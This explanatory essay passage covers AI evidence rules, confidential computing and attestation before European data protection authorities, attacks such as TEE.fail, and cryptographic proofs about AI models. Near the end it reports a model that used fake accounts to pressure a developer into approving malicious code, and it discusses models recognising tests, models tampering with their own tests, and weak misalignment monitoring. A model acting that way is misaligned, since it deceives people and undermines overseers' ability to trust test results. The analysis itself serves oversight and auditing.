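| 901(c), working draft | Authenticity, after a credible claim of AI fabrication | Persuade the judge that the item is probably genuine |
| 702, in force | Reliability of an expert's opinion | Persuade the judge that the opinion probably meets the four tests |
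| 707, revised draft | Reliability of AI output without an expert at trial | Persuade the judge of the same four points, ordinarily through an expert's explanation |

There is little evidence so far that federal courts need the deepfake rule. Of 931 federal judges who answered a survey, 15 had seen a party challenge evidence as a deepfake. That figure excludes fakes that nobody challenged. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Texas case in which an informant's fabricated recording led to another person's indictment. The committee learned of it only because a judge mentioned it in the survey.

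In May the committee postponed both AI rules until a conference with technical experts and trial lawyers at its autumn meeting, held in Boston on 15 October. Brinsa reports that the day opened with a panel on deepfakes. Shira Anderson, policy counsel at OpenAI, told the committee that she did not believe a scientific method for detecting AI images would exist in the future. She said watermarks are not a complete solution either, because companies use different systems and no single check works for all of them.

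Rule 707's prospects look poor. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI project because of the burden on litigators, the slow pace of rule-making and the difficulty of defining AI. Bellin writes that the proposal "did not survive" public comment. That is true of the text published in 2025, but in May the committee chose to revise the rule and keep studying it. The revised rule would need another round of public comment. Furman told the May meeting that a deepfake rule published that summer could take effect in December 2028 at the earliest. On the same timetable, a Rule 707 published in 2027 could not take effect until December 2029.

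### A signed reading of 42

Suppose a water company tests its supply with an analyser that signs every result. The analyser reports 42 milligrams of nitrate per litre, below the EU limit of 50, and the signature verifies. But the company has not calibrated the analyser for a year, and it now reads 20 per cent low. The true figure is 52.5, so the water is over the limit.

If a customer who fell ill sued in an American federal court, the company could probably authenticate the result with a technician's certificate. The signature would help to rebut a claim that someone had typed in the 42 afterwards. The customer would need the calibration records to challenge the accuracy of the number. An English court would presume that the analyser was working, and the company would not have to prove it unless the customer found some sign of a fault.

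The company could also sign its calibration records, which would make it hard to invent a calibration after the lawsuit began. But the accuracy of a signed calibration still depends on the reference sample and the technician who used it. The customer learns more from an independent laboratory that tests the same water. The equivalent for an AI system is to let somebody else rerun the test, which requires access to the system as it was on the day of the original test.

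## Confidential computing before data protection authorities, 2020 to 2026

Companies often have to answer for what happens on somebody else's computer. Suppose a clinic sends patients' scans to a cloud provider for analysis. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the clinic remains responsible for the scans, but it can't see for itself which program is reading them. Normally it relies on the provider's contract and audit reports. Confidential computing adds technical evidence, because the server's processor reports what it is running and hides the data from the provider's staff.

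Encryption has long protected data on disks and networks, but a program usually has to decrypt data to work on it. On an ordinary cloud server, the software that divides the machine among customers, called the hypervisor, can access all their memory. An employee or intruder who controls the hypervisor can therefore read the clinic's scans. A trusted execution environment is a hardware-isolated area of a processor that shields code and data from the machine's operator. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes one such design. The chip encrypts each customer's memory with a separate key that the hypervisor never receives, and it detects attempts to alter the contents. The provider can still switch off the clinic's program, which the design does not try to prevent.

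### From the measurement to the keys

Encrypted memory would not help the clinic much if the provider could run the program on an ordinary server and claim otherwise. Remote attestation is meant to expose this. On an AMD server it works roughly as follows:

1. **Measurement.** When the provider starts the clinic's virtual machine, a security processor inside the chip computes a hash value of everything it loads into the machine's memory.
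2. **Report.** The security processor puts this hash value into a report, together with the security settings and the version of its own firmware. It signs the report with a private key derived from a secret that the manufacturer built into the chip. The report can include a random number chosen by the clinic, so that nobody can replay an old one.
3. **Certificate chain.** The manufacturer certifies the matching public key. Its certificates lead back to its own root key, which shows that the report came from a genuine chip.
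4. **Comparison.** A verifier compares the hash value, settings and firmware version with a list of expected values.
5. **Release of the keys.** If everything matches, the clinic sends the environment the key that decrypts the scans.

The chain ends with a company such as AMD or Intel, whereas a chain for a qualified signature under eIDAS ends with public authorities. The clinic can verify the chain itself or leave that to another firm. In *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an informational document from the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues use the term "relying party" for the clinic's role. They point out that trust is a choice, so even after a verifier has assessed whether a machine is trustworthy, the clinic still has to decide whether to send it the scans.

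The hash value identifies the code but does not show whether the code is sound. If a developer has left in a line that copies every scan to an outside address, the chip will still measure that version accurately, and the clinic will release the key if the hash value is on the verifier's list. A later break-in may not show up either, because the measurement is taken when the program starts and does not change if an intruder exploits a bug while it is running.

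### Forged reports from genuine chips

The company that owns a cloud server usually also runs the hypervisor. According to Asad and colleagues, AMD's design is meant to protect against attacks through the software this company operates, but it relies on the company not to attack the running hardware. That seemed fairly safe while the equipment for spying on a server's memory traffic reportedly cost around $170,000.

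*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes a physical attack on servers that used second-hand equipment and cost under $1,000. The researchers disclosed it on 28 October 2025, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum. They placed a device between a server and its memory and recorded the encrypted traffic. Current server chips encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way each time, and the resulting patterns revealed secrets. The researchers extracted a key from Intel machines that counted as fully up to date. With it, they could produce attestation reports for programs running without any protection. A verifier would find nothing wrong with such a report, because its signature and certificate chain are valid.

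Intel and AMD do not intend these products to withstand physical attacks. Intel has indicated that it cannot fix the memory encryption in existing chips with an update. AMD has added a start-up check against a related kind of attack, and the chip's reports show whether it completed the check.

The attack needs physical access, so it now matters who has the machine, which ordinary attestation doesn't show. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, proposes that an organisation issue a certificate for the identity number of each chip it manages. A verifier would then check that certificate as well as the manufacturer's. A criminal with a server in his garage could no longer pass it off as one in a bank's data centre, even with a forged report. But Sakurai assumes that the organisation guards its machines properly. The scheme would not protect the clinic if its cloud provider were the attacker, which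 is when customers most want confidential computing to help.

Some attacks do not need physical access. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, used software alone to forge attestation reports on AMD's first generation of chips with this technology. In July, SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) described research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which found that a customer can check a legitimate server and still send encrypted data to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented this.

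Such discoveries also weaken old evidence. Suppose the clinic has to show in 2028 how its provider handled a scan in March 2025, and has kept the attestation report. An opponent could say that the provider had extracted the signing key and forged the report. A trusted timestamp from March 2025 would show that the report existed before TEE.fail was published. That would make forgery less likely, but someone may have known of the weakness earlier.

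### Guidance, a resolution and a test project

European data protection authorities have addressed confidential computing in guidance, a resolution and a report on a test project. None of these is a binding decision on whether a company complied with the law, and no court judgment appears to treat attestation as proof of compliance.

The GDPR does not mention attestation, but it requires companies to take security measures appropriate to the risk and to be able to demonstrate compliance. An attestation report can help show that they comply, but it creates no legal presumption of compliance, so an authority can give it whatever weight it deserves.

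### Readable data in another country

The Court of Justice held in *Schrems II* in July 2020 that a company sending personal data outside the EU under standard contract terms must check whether the destination's law undermines the protection, and must add safeguards if it does. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, published draft recommendations on such safeguards that November and a final version in June 2021.

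The EDPB (2021) worked through seven scenarios. In one, a company stores an encrypted backup with a foreign host. The EDPB accepts strong encryption as an effective safeguard if the company keeps the keys, or entrusts them to someone in Europe or in a country with equivalent protection. In another, a foreign cloud provider needs readable data to provide its service, and the authorities in its country have excessive powers to demand that data. For this case the EDPB was "incapable of envisioning an effective technical measure", given the state of the art. Encrypting the data on the network and on the disk is not enough if the provider has the keys.

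None of the scenarios mentions trusted execution environments, and it is debatable where they belong. The program needs readable scans, which suggests the cloud scenario. But the provider's staff do not need to see the scans, and the EDPB left room for future technology that would achieve the same purpose "without requiring access in the clear". It also accepted splitting the data among processors in different countries, so that each receives a fragment that is meaningless on its own. The EDPB therefore objected to providers that could read the data, not to all processing abroad.

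Attoresi, writing for the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, suggests that confidential computing could make it easier to comply with the transfer rules. This is plausible where the main danger is a curious employee or a hacker, but harder to accept where it is a government. The EDPB notes that some American providers must hand over data in their "possession, custody or control", and that this may extend to encryption keys. If a state can also order a provider to let its technicians into the server room, $1,000 worth of equipment may be enough to get the data.

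Where a contract lets a customer audit its provider, the EDPB also recommends that the provider keep tamper-proof access logs, for example by hashing them, and regularly send them to the customer. Auditors could then check the logs for disclosures to foreign authorities. If the provider sends the logs promptly, the customer can detect later deletions, but someone who read the memory directly would leave no entry.

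### The operator as attacker

Germany's federal and state data protection authorities, acting jointly as the Datenschutzkonferenz, adopted the resolution *Confidential Cloud Computing* on 16 June 2025 to help customers judge advertisements claiming that cloud data stays secret even from the operator.

The authorities' main criticism is that claims about confidential computing often do not specify the attacker. Engineers originally developed much of this technology to protect customers sharing a server from each other. The server's operator is a far stronger attacker because it has physical access to the machines and can manipulate their hardware and software. The authorities also want customers to distinguish between groups of the operator's staff and contractors, because encryption may stop a single dishonest administrator but not the company as a whole.

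They reject the claim that control over the processing passes entirely to the customer. The operator can still interrupt the service or unlawfully delete data. Data remains secret from the operator only if the operator can never learn or use the decryption key. The operator has to prove this, which includes showing that it could not replace a customer's key with one of its own. Data may also be briefly readable when it moves from encrypted storage to encrypted memory, if the system changes keys in between.

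Data protection authorities cautiously welcome attestation. A chip may be able to certify that it is running a program in a protected environment, but customers often can't see the result because the developer has to build the application specially to pass it on to them. Customers also need to know the assumptions behind a security analysis, typically including that nobody attacks the hardware physically. The authorities say the technology can add a great deal of security if that assumption holds, but it does not have the promised effect if the operator has to give a third party physical access or hand over keys.

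The authorities conclude that customers should generally assume a cloud operator can access the data. They still recommend confidential computing as an additional layer of defence, and ask companies to document their reasoning. Four months later, TEE.fail showed the authorities' concern about physical access was justified.

### Video from Volvo's trucks

Sweden's data protection authority, Integritetsskyddsmyndigheten (IMY), examined a specific system in its "sandbox", a programme in which it discusses the law with organisations developing new technology. The project's final report, *Trusted execution environments for connected vehicles*, is dated 30 March 2026. The participants were Volvo Group, the telecommunications supplier Ericsson, and CanaryBit, which develops software for secure data processing.

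Cameras and sensors on Volvo's trucks record video and positions. A truck's own computer is not powerful enough to process all of this data, so Volvo wants to send it to servers that a mobile network operator would run. The video may show pedestrians and other drivers, so it can contain personal data.

Each truck would get its own trusted execution environment. The system would verify the truck's identity and authorisation, then use attestation to check that the environment was genuine and unaltered and contained only approved code. It would release the keys to decrypt the video only after these checks passed. If a later check failed, the environment would shut down and erase its contents, which IMY compares to a self-destructing safe. More frequent checks would detect changes sooner.

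In many commercial services, the cloud provider both owns the servers and runs the attestation service, so customers must rely on its assurances. Here Volvo would decide which code and settings were acceptable and would control the encryption keys. The operator would supply hardware, computing power and network capacity, but could not approve an environment or influence the attestation. Ericsson and CanaryBit would supply the software, including the attestation function. IMY adds that an independent third party could run the verifier instead, which might separate the roles more clearly.

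IMY considers that such an environment can strengthen Volvo's control over its data and help the company demonstrate that the processing is secure. But it states that using the technology does not in itself guarantee compliance with data protection law. Bugs in the application, bad configuration, an unclear division of responsibilities or attacks on the hardware could undermine the protection, all of which depends on the chip's manufacturer.

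IMY's report assessed the design of a service that was not yet running. It did not test whether the finished system keeps the operator out. The Confidential Computing Consortium (2026), an industry body, nevertheless calls the report the first European regulatory assessment of the technology "grounded in a real operational deployment scenario".

### Is the operator a processor?

Under the GDPR, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. A processor needs a contract with prescribed contents and has its own duties, including some on security. It must also help the controller respond when, for example, somebody asks for a copy of their data. Volvo would be the controller, but IMY found it harder to decide whether the mobile operator would be a processor.

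IMY calls processor status the natural starting point, and says that providers of most commercial services of this kind would have it. It then lists factors that could point the other way in Volvo's project:

- Volvo controls the attestation function, the access rights and the keys.
- Each environment is temporary, so no personal data remains for the operator to return or delete.
- The operator only supplies infrastructure and computing power, and does not control what runs in the environment.
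- The operator has no technical means of reading the content, even for support or repairs.
- The operator could not in practice help Volvo with requests from the people in the video.
- Volvo can show that the data is secure without giving the operator instructions on processing it.

Together these factors "may weigh against" treating the operator as a processor. The answer would depend on how the service worked in practice, and Volvo would have to show that the barriers to access were effective. This is not a ruling that attestation exempts a cloud provider from the GDPR, and the operator would still be responsible for its own customer and traffic data.

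The EDPB's earlier guidelines contain examples that support both sides. A cleaning company is normally not a processor, even if a cleaner might glimpse a document on a desk. A hosting company usually is one, even if its customer has encrypted the files. The hosting example is awkward for IMY because it means a company can be a processor without being able to read the data. IMY distinguishes Volvo's case by pointing out that a host stores data continuously, while Volvo's environments would disappear after use. But the GDPR's definition of processing includes using data as well as storing it, and the operator's hardware would do the computing.

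IMY's best argument is that the law gives processors duties because they can affect how well the data is protected, so it makes little sense to impose these duties on a company that can't influence the processing. However, the operator would control who could enter the server room, an important safeguard that the attacks of 2025 made more important. Volvo could address this by writing strict physical security rules into the contract, but the operator would then have a real part in protecting the video and would look more like a processor.

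### Personal data for one company but not another

If the operator sees only encrypted data, it may not be holding personal data. The Court of Justice addressed a similar question on 4 September 2025 in *EDPS v SRB* (C-413/23 P). The Single Resolution Board, an EU body that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from people affected by the failure of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. It sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names, and only the Board could match the codes to the people. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) found that the Board should have told the commenters that Deloitte might receive their data.

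The Court held that such data is not necessarily personal for everyone who holds it. It is personal for a recipient if the recipient can identify the people concerned by means it is reasonably likely to use. The Board knew who had written the comments, so the data was personal for the Board. Its duty to tell people who would receive their data depended on its own position when it collected the data, not on whether Deloitte could later identify them.

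IMY cites the judgment for the point that the same information can be personal data for one company but not for another that is "effectively shielded" from identifying anyone. It stops short of declaring that the video would not be personal data for the mobile operator. For Volvo, it treats the whole process, from the camera to the trusted execution environment, as subject to the GDPR. Under the Court's reasoning, the operator's inability to read the video would not relieve Volvo of its own duties.

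The test of what is "reasonably likely" takes account of cost, time and available technology, so a cheaper attack makes it harder to argue that the operator is shielded. But cost alone is not decisive. In the earlier *Breyer* case, the Court said that a means of identification is not reasonably likely if the law prohibits it or if it would take disproportionate effort. A Swedish mobile operator would have little reason to break its contract, and perhaps the law, to watch traffic videos. It is harder to argue that a provider is shielded if it is in a country where the authorities can order it to extract the data.

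### Do the German and Swedish authorities disagree?

The German authorities tell customers to assume that an operator can generally gain access, while IMY describes an operator that technically cannot. They differ partly because they asked different questions.

| | EDPB | Datenschutzkonferenz | IMY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Can technology protect data abroad from foreign authorities? | Can a cloud service keep data secret from its operator? | Is the operator in Volvo's project a processor? |
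| Main threat | A state that can compel the provider | An operator that may manipulate its own hardware and software | Unauthorised access through infrastructure that Volvo does not control |
| Conclusion | No effective measure known if the provider needs readable data | Assume that the operator can gain access, but use the technology as an extra layer | Several factors weigh against processor status |

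The authorities also assume different attackers. The Germans treat the operator as a potential attacker both as the company running the software and as the company holding the hardware, two roles that Asad and colleagues distinguish. IMY's account of an operator without access is convincing only for the software role. IMY mentions advanced hardware attacks as a limit of the technology but does not work out what they would mean for an operator with the server in its own building.

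The two positions are compatible on most practical points. Under both, control of the keys is essential, attestation is valuable when the customer can check it, and the technology supplements other safeguards. The German resolution also allows for more definite conclusions when the attacker is clearly specified. Volvo could try to meet that condition by stating which chips the operator will use, who can access them and what happens if researchers break their security.

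Authorities could still disagree over a system like Volvo's. A German authority that started from the resolution would probably want proof that the operator could not attack its own servers. Without it, the authority would give little weight to the factor about technical access and might well treat the operator as a processor. IMY might reach the same result once the service was running, since it also expects Volvo to demonstrate that the barriers work. IMY says it may have to revisit its assessment after new legislation, case law or EDPB guidance.

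### Whose verifier?

CanaryBit's *When the Cloud Can't Be Trusted* (2026) calls the verifier the "linchpin" of lawful data processing in such a system. CanaryBit took part in the project and develops this kind of software, but IMY's reasoning supports this claim. A cloud provider that checks its own machines could approve an environment its customer would reject.

Volvo's control of the verifier protects it from the operator but gives no one else protection from Volvo. Suppose Volvo told IMY that its program blurred every face before saving any video, and produced a year of successful attestation reports. Because Volvo would have chosen the expected hash values, the reports would show only that the operator's servers had started the program Volvo had approved. A similar limit applies when an AI developer attests its own evaluation.

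To check the claim, IMY or an independent expert would have to read the program's source code, confirm that it blurs faces, build the program and compute its hash. They could then compare that hash with the ones in the reports, and check the signatures without relying on Volvo's verifier. They would also have to find out whether Volvo sent the same video anywhere else, because a second server running a different program would not appear in the first server's reports.

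## What can be proved cryptographically about an AI system

An inspector can read Volvo's program to see whether it blurs faces, but nobody can read a large language model this way, because its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, that are adjusted during training. People learn what the model does mainly by testing it. Claims about such a model therefore differ widely in what a proof would have to cover.

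| Claim | What a proof has to cover | Available method | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers are using model A | The weights and all the software that shapes the answers | Hash values with remote attestation, or a zero-knowledge proof for each answer | Sound chips and an honest manufacturer, or sound mathematics |
| Model A gave toxic answers to 2.4 per cent of test B | The weights, questions, scoring program and result | A test inside a trusted execution environment, or a zero-knowledge proof | The same, and that the developer discloses its other attempts |
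| Model A learned only from dataset C | Every step of the training | A training-run certificate | The dataset contains what its label claims |
| The log holds every answer from March | Each entry, the order and the absence of gaps | Signed, chained records | The software reports every event truthfully |
| Model A is safe | Behaviour in situations nobody has tested | None | |

### Which model is answering

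A hash value identifies a file of weights exactly, but it does not show which file a server is using. Showing that requires attested software that loads the weights and reports their hash value. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that works this way. The service's public policy lists the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the system prompt, a standing instruction that users normally do not see.

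The policy has to cover more than the weights because other software can change the answers. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives each possible token a score z, and the token's probability is proportional to e<sup>z</sup>. Camargo (*The Invisible Editorial Layer*, 2026) notes that the operator can adjust these scores before the system picks a token. Suppose a model rates two brands of running shoe equally, so each has a 50 per cent chance of being recommended. If the operator adds 1.1 to one brand's score, its odds triple and its chance rises to 75 per cent, while the weights and their hash value stay the same. Camargo proves that such adjustments can imitate any other model's probabilities, provided the original model gives some chance to every token the other model might pick. Someone who sees only the answers therefore cannot tell whether a bias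 comes from the weights or from the operator's adjustments.

AI agents, which carry out tasks with outside tools, are harder to cover with attestation. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) explains that outside databases and services are wholly or partly beyond what attestation covers. Attestation could show which agent looked up a patient's allergies, but not whether the database was correct.

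Attestation slows a model down very little. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that running on an attested GPU, the type of chip that runs most large models, slows a Llama model with 8 billion weights by under 7 per cent and one with 70 billion by close to zero. According to earlier research cited in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026), much of the delay comes from moving data between the main processor and the GPU. This probably explains why larger models slow down less, since they do more computation for each piece of data they receive.

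### Proving a calculation without showing it

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else about the secret behind it, which here is the model's weights. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without disclosing them, and then proves that the committed model gives a certain output for a certain input. The developer can always produce an acceptable proof of a true result but has only a negligible chance of getting a false one accepted.

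Checking the proof can be much faster than redoing the calculation because a wrong result differs from the right one at almost every point. Suppose a developer claims that (x + 1)(x + 2) equals x<sup>2</sup> + 4x + 2. The correct answer is x<sup>2</sup> + 3x + 2, and the two expressions agree only when x is 0. An auditor who picks x at random from more than 10<sup>76</sup> numbers will almost certainly expose the error with one comparison. Proof systems turn a model's multiplications into claims about much larger expressions and test them at random points. Other techniques keep the weights hidden during the test.

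Producing the proof is slow because every elementary step of the model requires computationally intensive cryptographic operations. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) reports that the zkLLM system can prove a calculation by a 13-billion-weight model on a 2,048-token text in under 15 minutes. Another system, zkPyTorch, takes 150 seconds per token for an 8-billion-weight Llama model, so a 500-token answer would take almost 21 hours. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (2025) considers such proofs infeasible for conversations with a 70-billion-weight model. In *NanoZK*, Wang (2026) splits the model into layers that different machines can prove at the same time, and links the proofs with hash values. An auditor can save time by checking only some layers, but must check them all to get the full guarantee.

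A much faster method gives up part of the guarantee. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the server commits to every intermediate value of its calculation in a Merkle tree. The client picks a random value in the output and checks that it follows from the values that feed into it. It then picks one of those values, checks it in the same way, and continues back to the input. Checking values scattered at random works badly because a substituted model tends to differ only in the later layers. For Llama-2-7B, which has 7 billion weights, the method reduced the time to produce a proof from minutes to milliseconds.

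The formal guarantee applies only when the server has substituted a model that behaves substantially differently. The check also detected several other ways of cheating that the researchers tried, but a cleverer one might succeed. The values the server opens reveal something about the weights, so the method is not zero-knowledge. It could still suit a regulator who checks thousands of answers and can fine the provider. Such a regulator would look for practices such as "fairwashing", in which a provider shows auditors an unbiased model and gives customers a biased one.

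### Which test produced the score

Attested tests deal with two secrets at once. A developer does not want to hand over its weights, and an auditor does not want to reveal its questions, because the developer could train the next model on them. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that works as follows:

1. A trusted execution environment starts up, creates a key pair and includes the public key in its attestation report.
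2. The auditor and the developer check the report. Each then encrypts its files so that only the environment can read them.
3. The environment computes the hash values of the model, the test program and the questions, runs the test and releases a single overall score.
4. It signs a statement that binds these hash values to the score, and publishes the statement in a public log.

A customer can later use a service in another trusted execution environment, which runs a model only if its hash matches the one in the log.

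The prototype tested an 8-billion-weight Llama model with 500 prompts for each of three standard benchmark tests. It ran on Amazon's hardware without a GPU and produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU. Schnabl and colleagues report that it cost 21.7 times as much as the GPU, but the prices they give, $5.80 and $0.12 per 100,000 tokens, differ by a factor of about 48. The 21.7 figure is consistent with an ordinary processor without the protection.

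The environment had too little memory for the full model, so the researchers tested a compressed copy. It answered 51.4 per cent of a general-knowledge test correctly, against 58.9 per cent for the uncompressed model on the GPU. The method can prove that the copy came from the original, but not that the two behave alike. Everyone also has to trust Amazon, which made the secure hardware and ran the cloud.

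*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, November 2026) reports a test of a commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on one attested Nvidia H100 GPU. The questions came from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and no model had processed them before. AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, encrypted the questions and judged the answers. The Singapore government's AI safety institute supplied a separate set of questions on harmful content in a local context. The test was a large advance on a 2024 pilot, which used the old GPT-2 model and five rows of data.

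Each side also had to approve code that might contain the other's trade secrets. Trask and colleagues let each side hide parts of its code if a tool confirms that those parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out. But Gemini's software relied on proprietary functions that would have taken too long to replace, so AVERI could not inspect or approve all of it. AVERI knew this and accepted the arrangement.

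Google also owned the model, ran the cloud, and signed and verified the attestation, so AVERI depended heavily on the company it was hiding the questions from. The experiment shows that a commercial model can run in such a set-up, but is weaker evidence that the questions were safe from Google. Trask and colleagues give no scores, and they took their figure for the slowdown, less than 5 per cent, from Nvidia rather than measuring it themselves.

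Zero-knowledge proofs could remove the need to trust a chip maker. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the developer commit to its weights before the auditor chooses the questions. The developer then cannot adjust the model to suit the questions, and has to prove the committed model's score. For a text of 512 tokens, the paper estimates that proving takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. Checking a proof takes less than half a second. At 131 seconds each, 500 questions would take about 18 hours on one GPU.

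These times are sums of separate measurements of the main operations on made-up numbers, not the time for a complete proof on a real model. The developer also sees the questions, so the auditor cannot safely reuse them. A typical score of this kind measures the probability the model assigns to a prepared text, such as a refusal, which is not quite the same as whether it would refuse when generating its own text.

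Neither approach shows how many other tests the developer ran. Trask and colleagues mention a leading laboratory that tested 27 private versions of its model on a public ranking and published the best result. All 27 could have had genuine attestations, just as the adviser with 1,024 forecasts had a genuine timestamp.

### What went into the training

A training-run certificate would show that a model came from a stated program and dataset. During training, the program repeatedly feeds the model data, measures its error and adjusts its weights, so a complete proof has to cover every adjustment. Liang and colleagues list proving times for earlier systems. One took 10 minutes, after an hour of preparation, for a simple statistical model with about 1,000 weights. Another, Kaizen, took 882 seconds to prove a single training step for an image-recognition network with 10 million weights. At that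 speed, proving 100,000 steps would take almost three years, and the network is less than a thousandth the size of a 13-billion-weight model.

Liang and colleagues call their system a "proof of training", but it proves only how the finished model performs, which avoids the computation needed to prove the training itself. A developer could therefore get a valid certificate for a model trained on stolen books.

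Alternatively, an auditor could repeat the training, or randomly chosen parts of it, and compare the results. A full repeat needs access to the data and as much computing power as the original. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider partial repeats on a separate, trusted group of machines. They list detecting data and code designed to fool such a check as an unsolved problem.

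Baker and colleagues also distinguish between checking the training that a developer declares and finding training that it does not declare. A certificate helps only with checking declared training. To find hidden training, they suggest power meters and network monitors in data centres, along with whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. They expect that developers could probably get around the chips and monitoring devices until research advances substantially, whereas whistleblower programmes and interviews need relatively little preparation.

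*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) likewise calls it an open problem to verify facts about training data without direct access to the data. No developer appears to have certified the complete training of a leading model by any of these methods. Even a perfect certificate would identify the dataset only by its hash value, so someone would still have to inspect the data to determine whether the developer had the right to use it.

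### What the log leaves out

Chained logs are the easiest of these methods to apply, because the computation they require does not depend on the size of the model. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (Kao, 2026) proposes one for uses such as clinical trials. For each event, the software hashes a fixed set of facts, such as the input, the output and the model version, and signs the resulting record. It then chains the records with hash values, much as Haber and Stornetta chained their timestamps. All records have the same length, so an outsider can't tell from a record's length that it contains a medical scan.

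Kao, who works for a company that builds regulated AI systems, proves that nobody can alter a record undetected without breaking the hash function or forging a signature. The proof assumes that the signing key is safe and that somebody keeps an earlier link of the chain for comparison. Kao's claim that valid evidence "can only originate from honest executions" goes too far, because the software will also sign a false event reported by a faulty program, just as a tachograph signs the false signal from a sensor with a magnet on it.

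A tamper-evident log can also omit the information needed to show compliance. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping to build biological weapons did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 until April 2026. Even a complete, tamper-evident log of these chats would have exposed the problem only if each entry recorded whether the filters had run and somebody checked.

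### How far the prototypes reach

| Prototype | What it checks | Model | Reported time or slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schnabl and colleagues | Test score | Llama, 8 billion weights, compressed | About 110 times slower than a GPU |
| Trask and colleagues | Test with secret questions | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Under 5 per cent slower, according to Nvidia |
| zkLLM | One calculation, in full | 13 billion weights | Under 15 minutes |
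| zkPyTorch | One answer, in full | Llama, 8 billion weights | 150 seconds per token |
| Anchuri and colleagues | One answer, by sampling | Llama, 7 billion weights | Milliseconds |
| Liang and colleagues | Score on the auditor's text | Up to 13 billion weights | 131 seconds, main operations only |
| Kaizen | One step of training | 10 million weights | 882 seconds |

Hash values and chained logs already work for the most advanced models, known as frontier models, but zero-knowledge proofs do not. None of these zero-knowledge prototypes handles more than 13 billion weights, and frontier models are growing beyond trillions, according to Trask and colleagues.

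Attested tests are much closer to handling a model with a trillion weights. At one byte each, the weights would fill 1,000 gigabytes and need at least 13 GPUs like the one in the Gemini test. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes newer systems that encrypt the connections between GPUs and let a customer verify the whole setup, but Trask and colleagues leave tests on large groups of machines to future work.

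### A passed test and a safe model

Suppose an attested test shows that a model refused all 500 of an auditor's dangerous requests. At 95 per cent confidence, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.6 per cent. If users send a million similar requests a year, that rate would produce about 6,000 harmful answers. This assumes that users' requests resemble the auditor's, but people who want to misuse a model will look for wording that the test missed.

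A model may also recognise the test and behave better than usual. Suppose a safe model passes 99 times in 100. If an unsafe model doesn't recognise the test and passes only 10 times in 100, a pass is about ten times as likely from the safe model, so it is useful evidence of safety. If the unsafe model recognises the test and passes 95 times in 100, the ratio falls to 1.04 and a pass provides almost no evidence of safety, even though the attestation is just as valid.

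Cryptographic attestation can show which model ran, but not why it behaved as it did. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that, in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, an Anthropic model used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was due to improved training or to the models' awareness of being tested. Attesting every run would not settle that disagreement.

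Trask and colleagues speculate that attestation could at least stop a model from tampering with its own test, because the hash value would no longer match. This would require measuring the software repeatedly during the test, since ordinary attestation records only the software the machine started with.

Baker and colleagues note that even a verified score does not show whether the rule behind it addresses the actual danger. For some dangers, nobody knows what a good rule would be. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that no settled methods exist for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and that talk of "verifying" safety may be premature. Developers report results on such behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on the tests.

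### What METR weighed

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, assessed this whole argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October.

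Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they attributed this mainly to the models not being capable enough to cause such harm, rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

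Attestation could support parts of Anthropic's argument, for example that a certain test ran on a certain model or that the monitoring software was switched on. It could not show how much misconduct the monitoring would miss. It also could not support the claims that experience with earlier models is a good guide to new ones, or that Anthropic has thought of all the important ways things could go wrong. The report lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes and may have hidden abilities.

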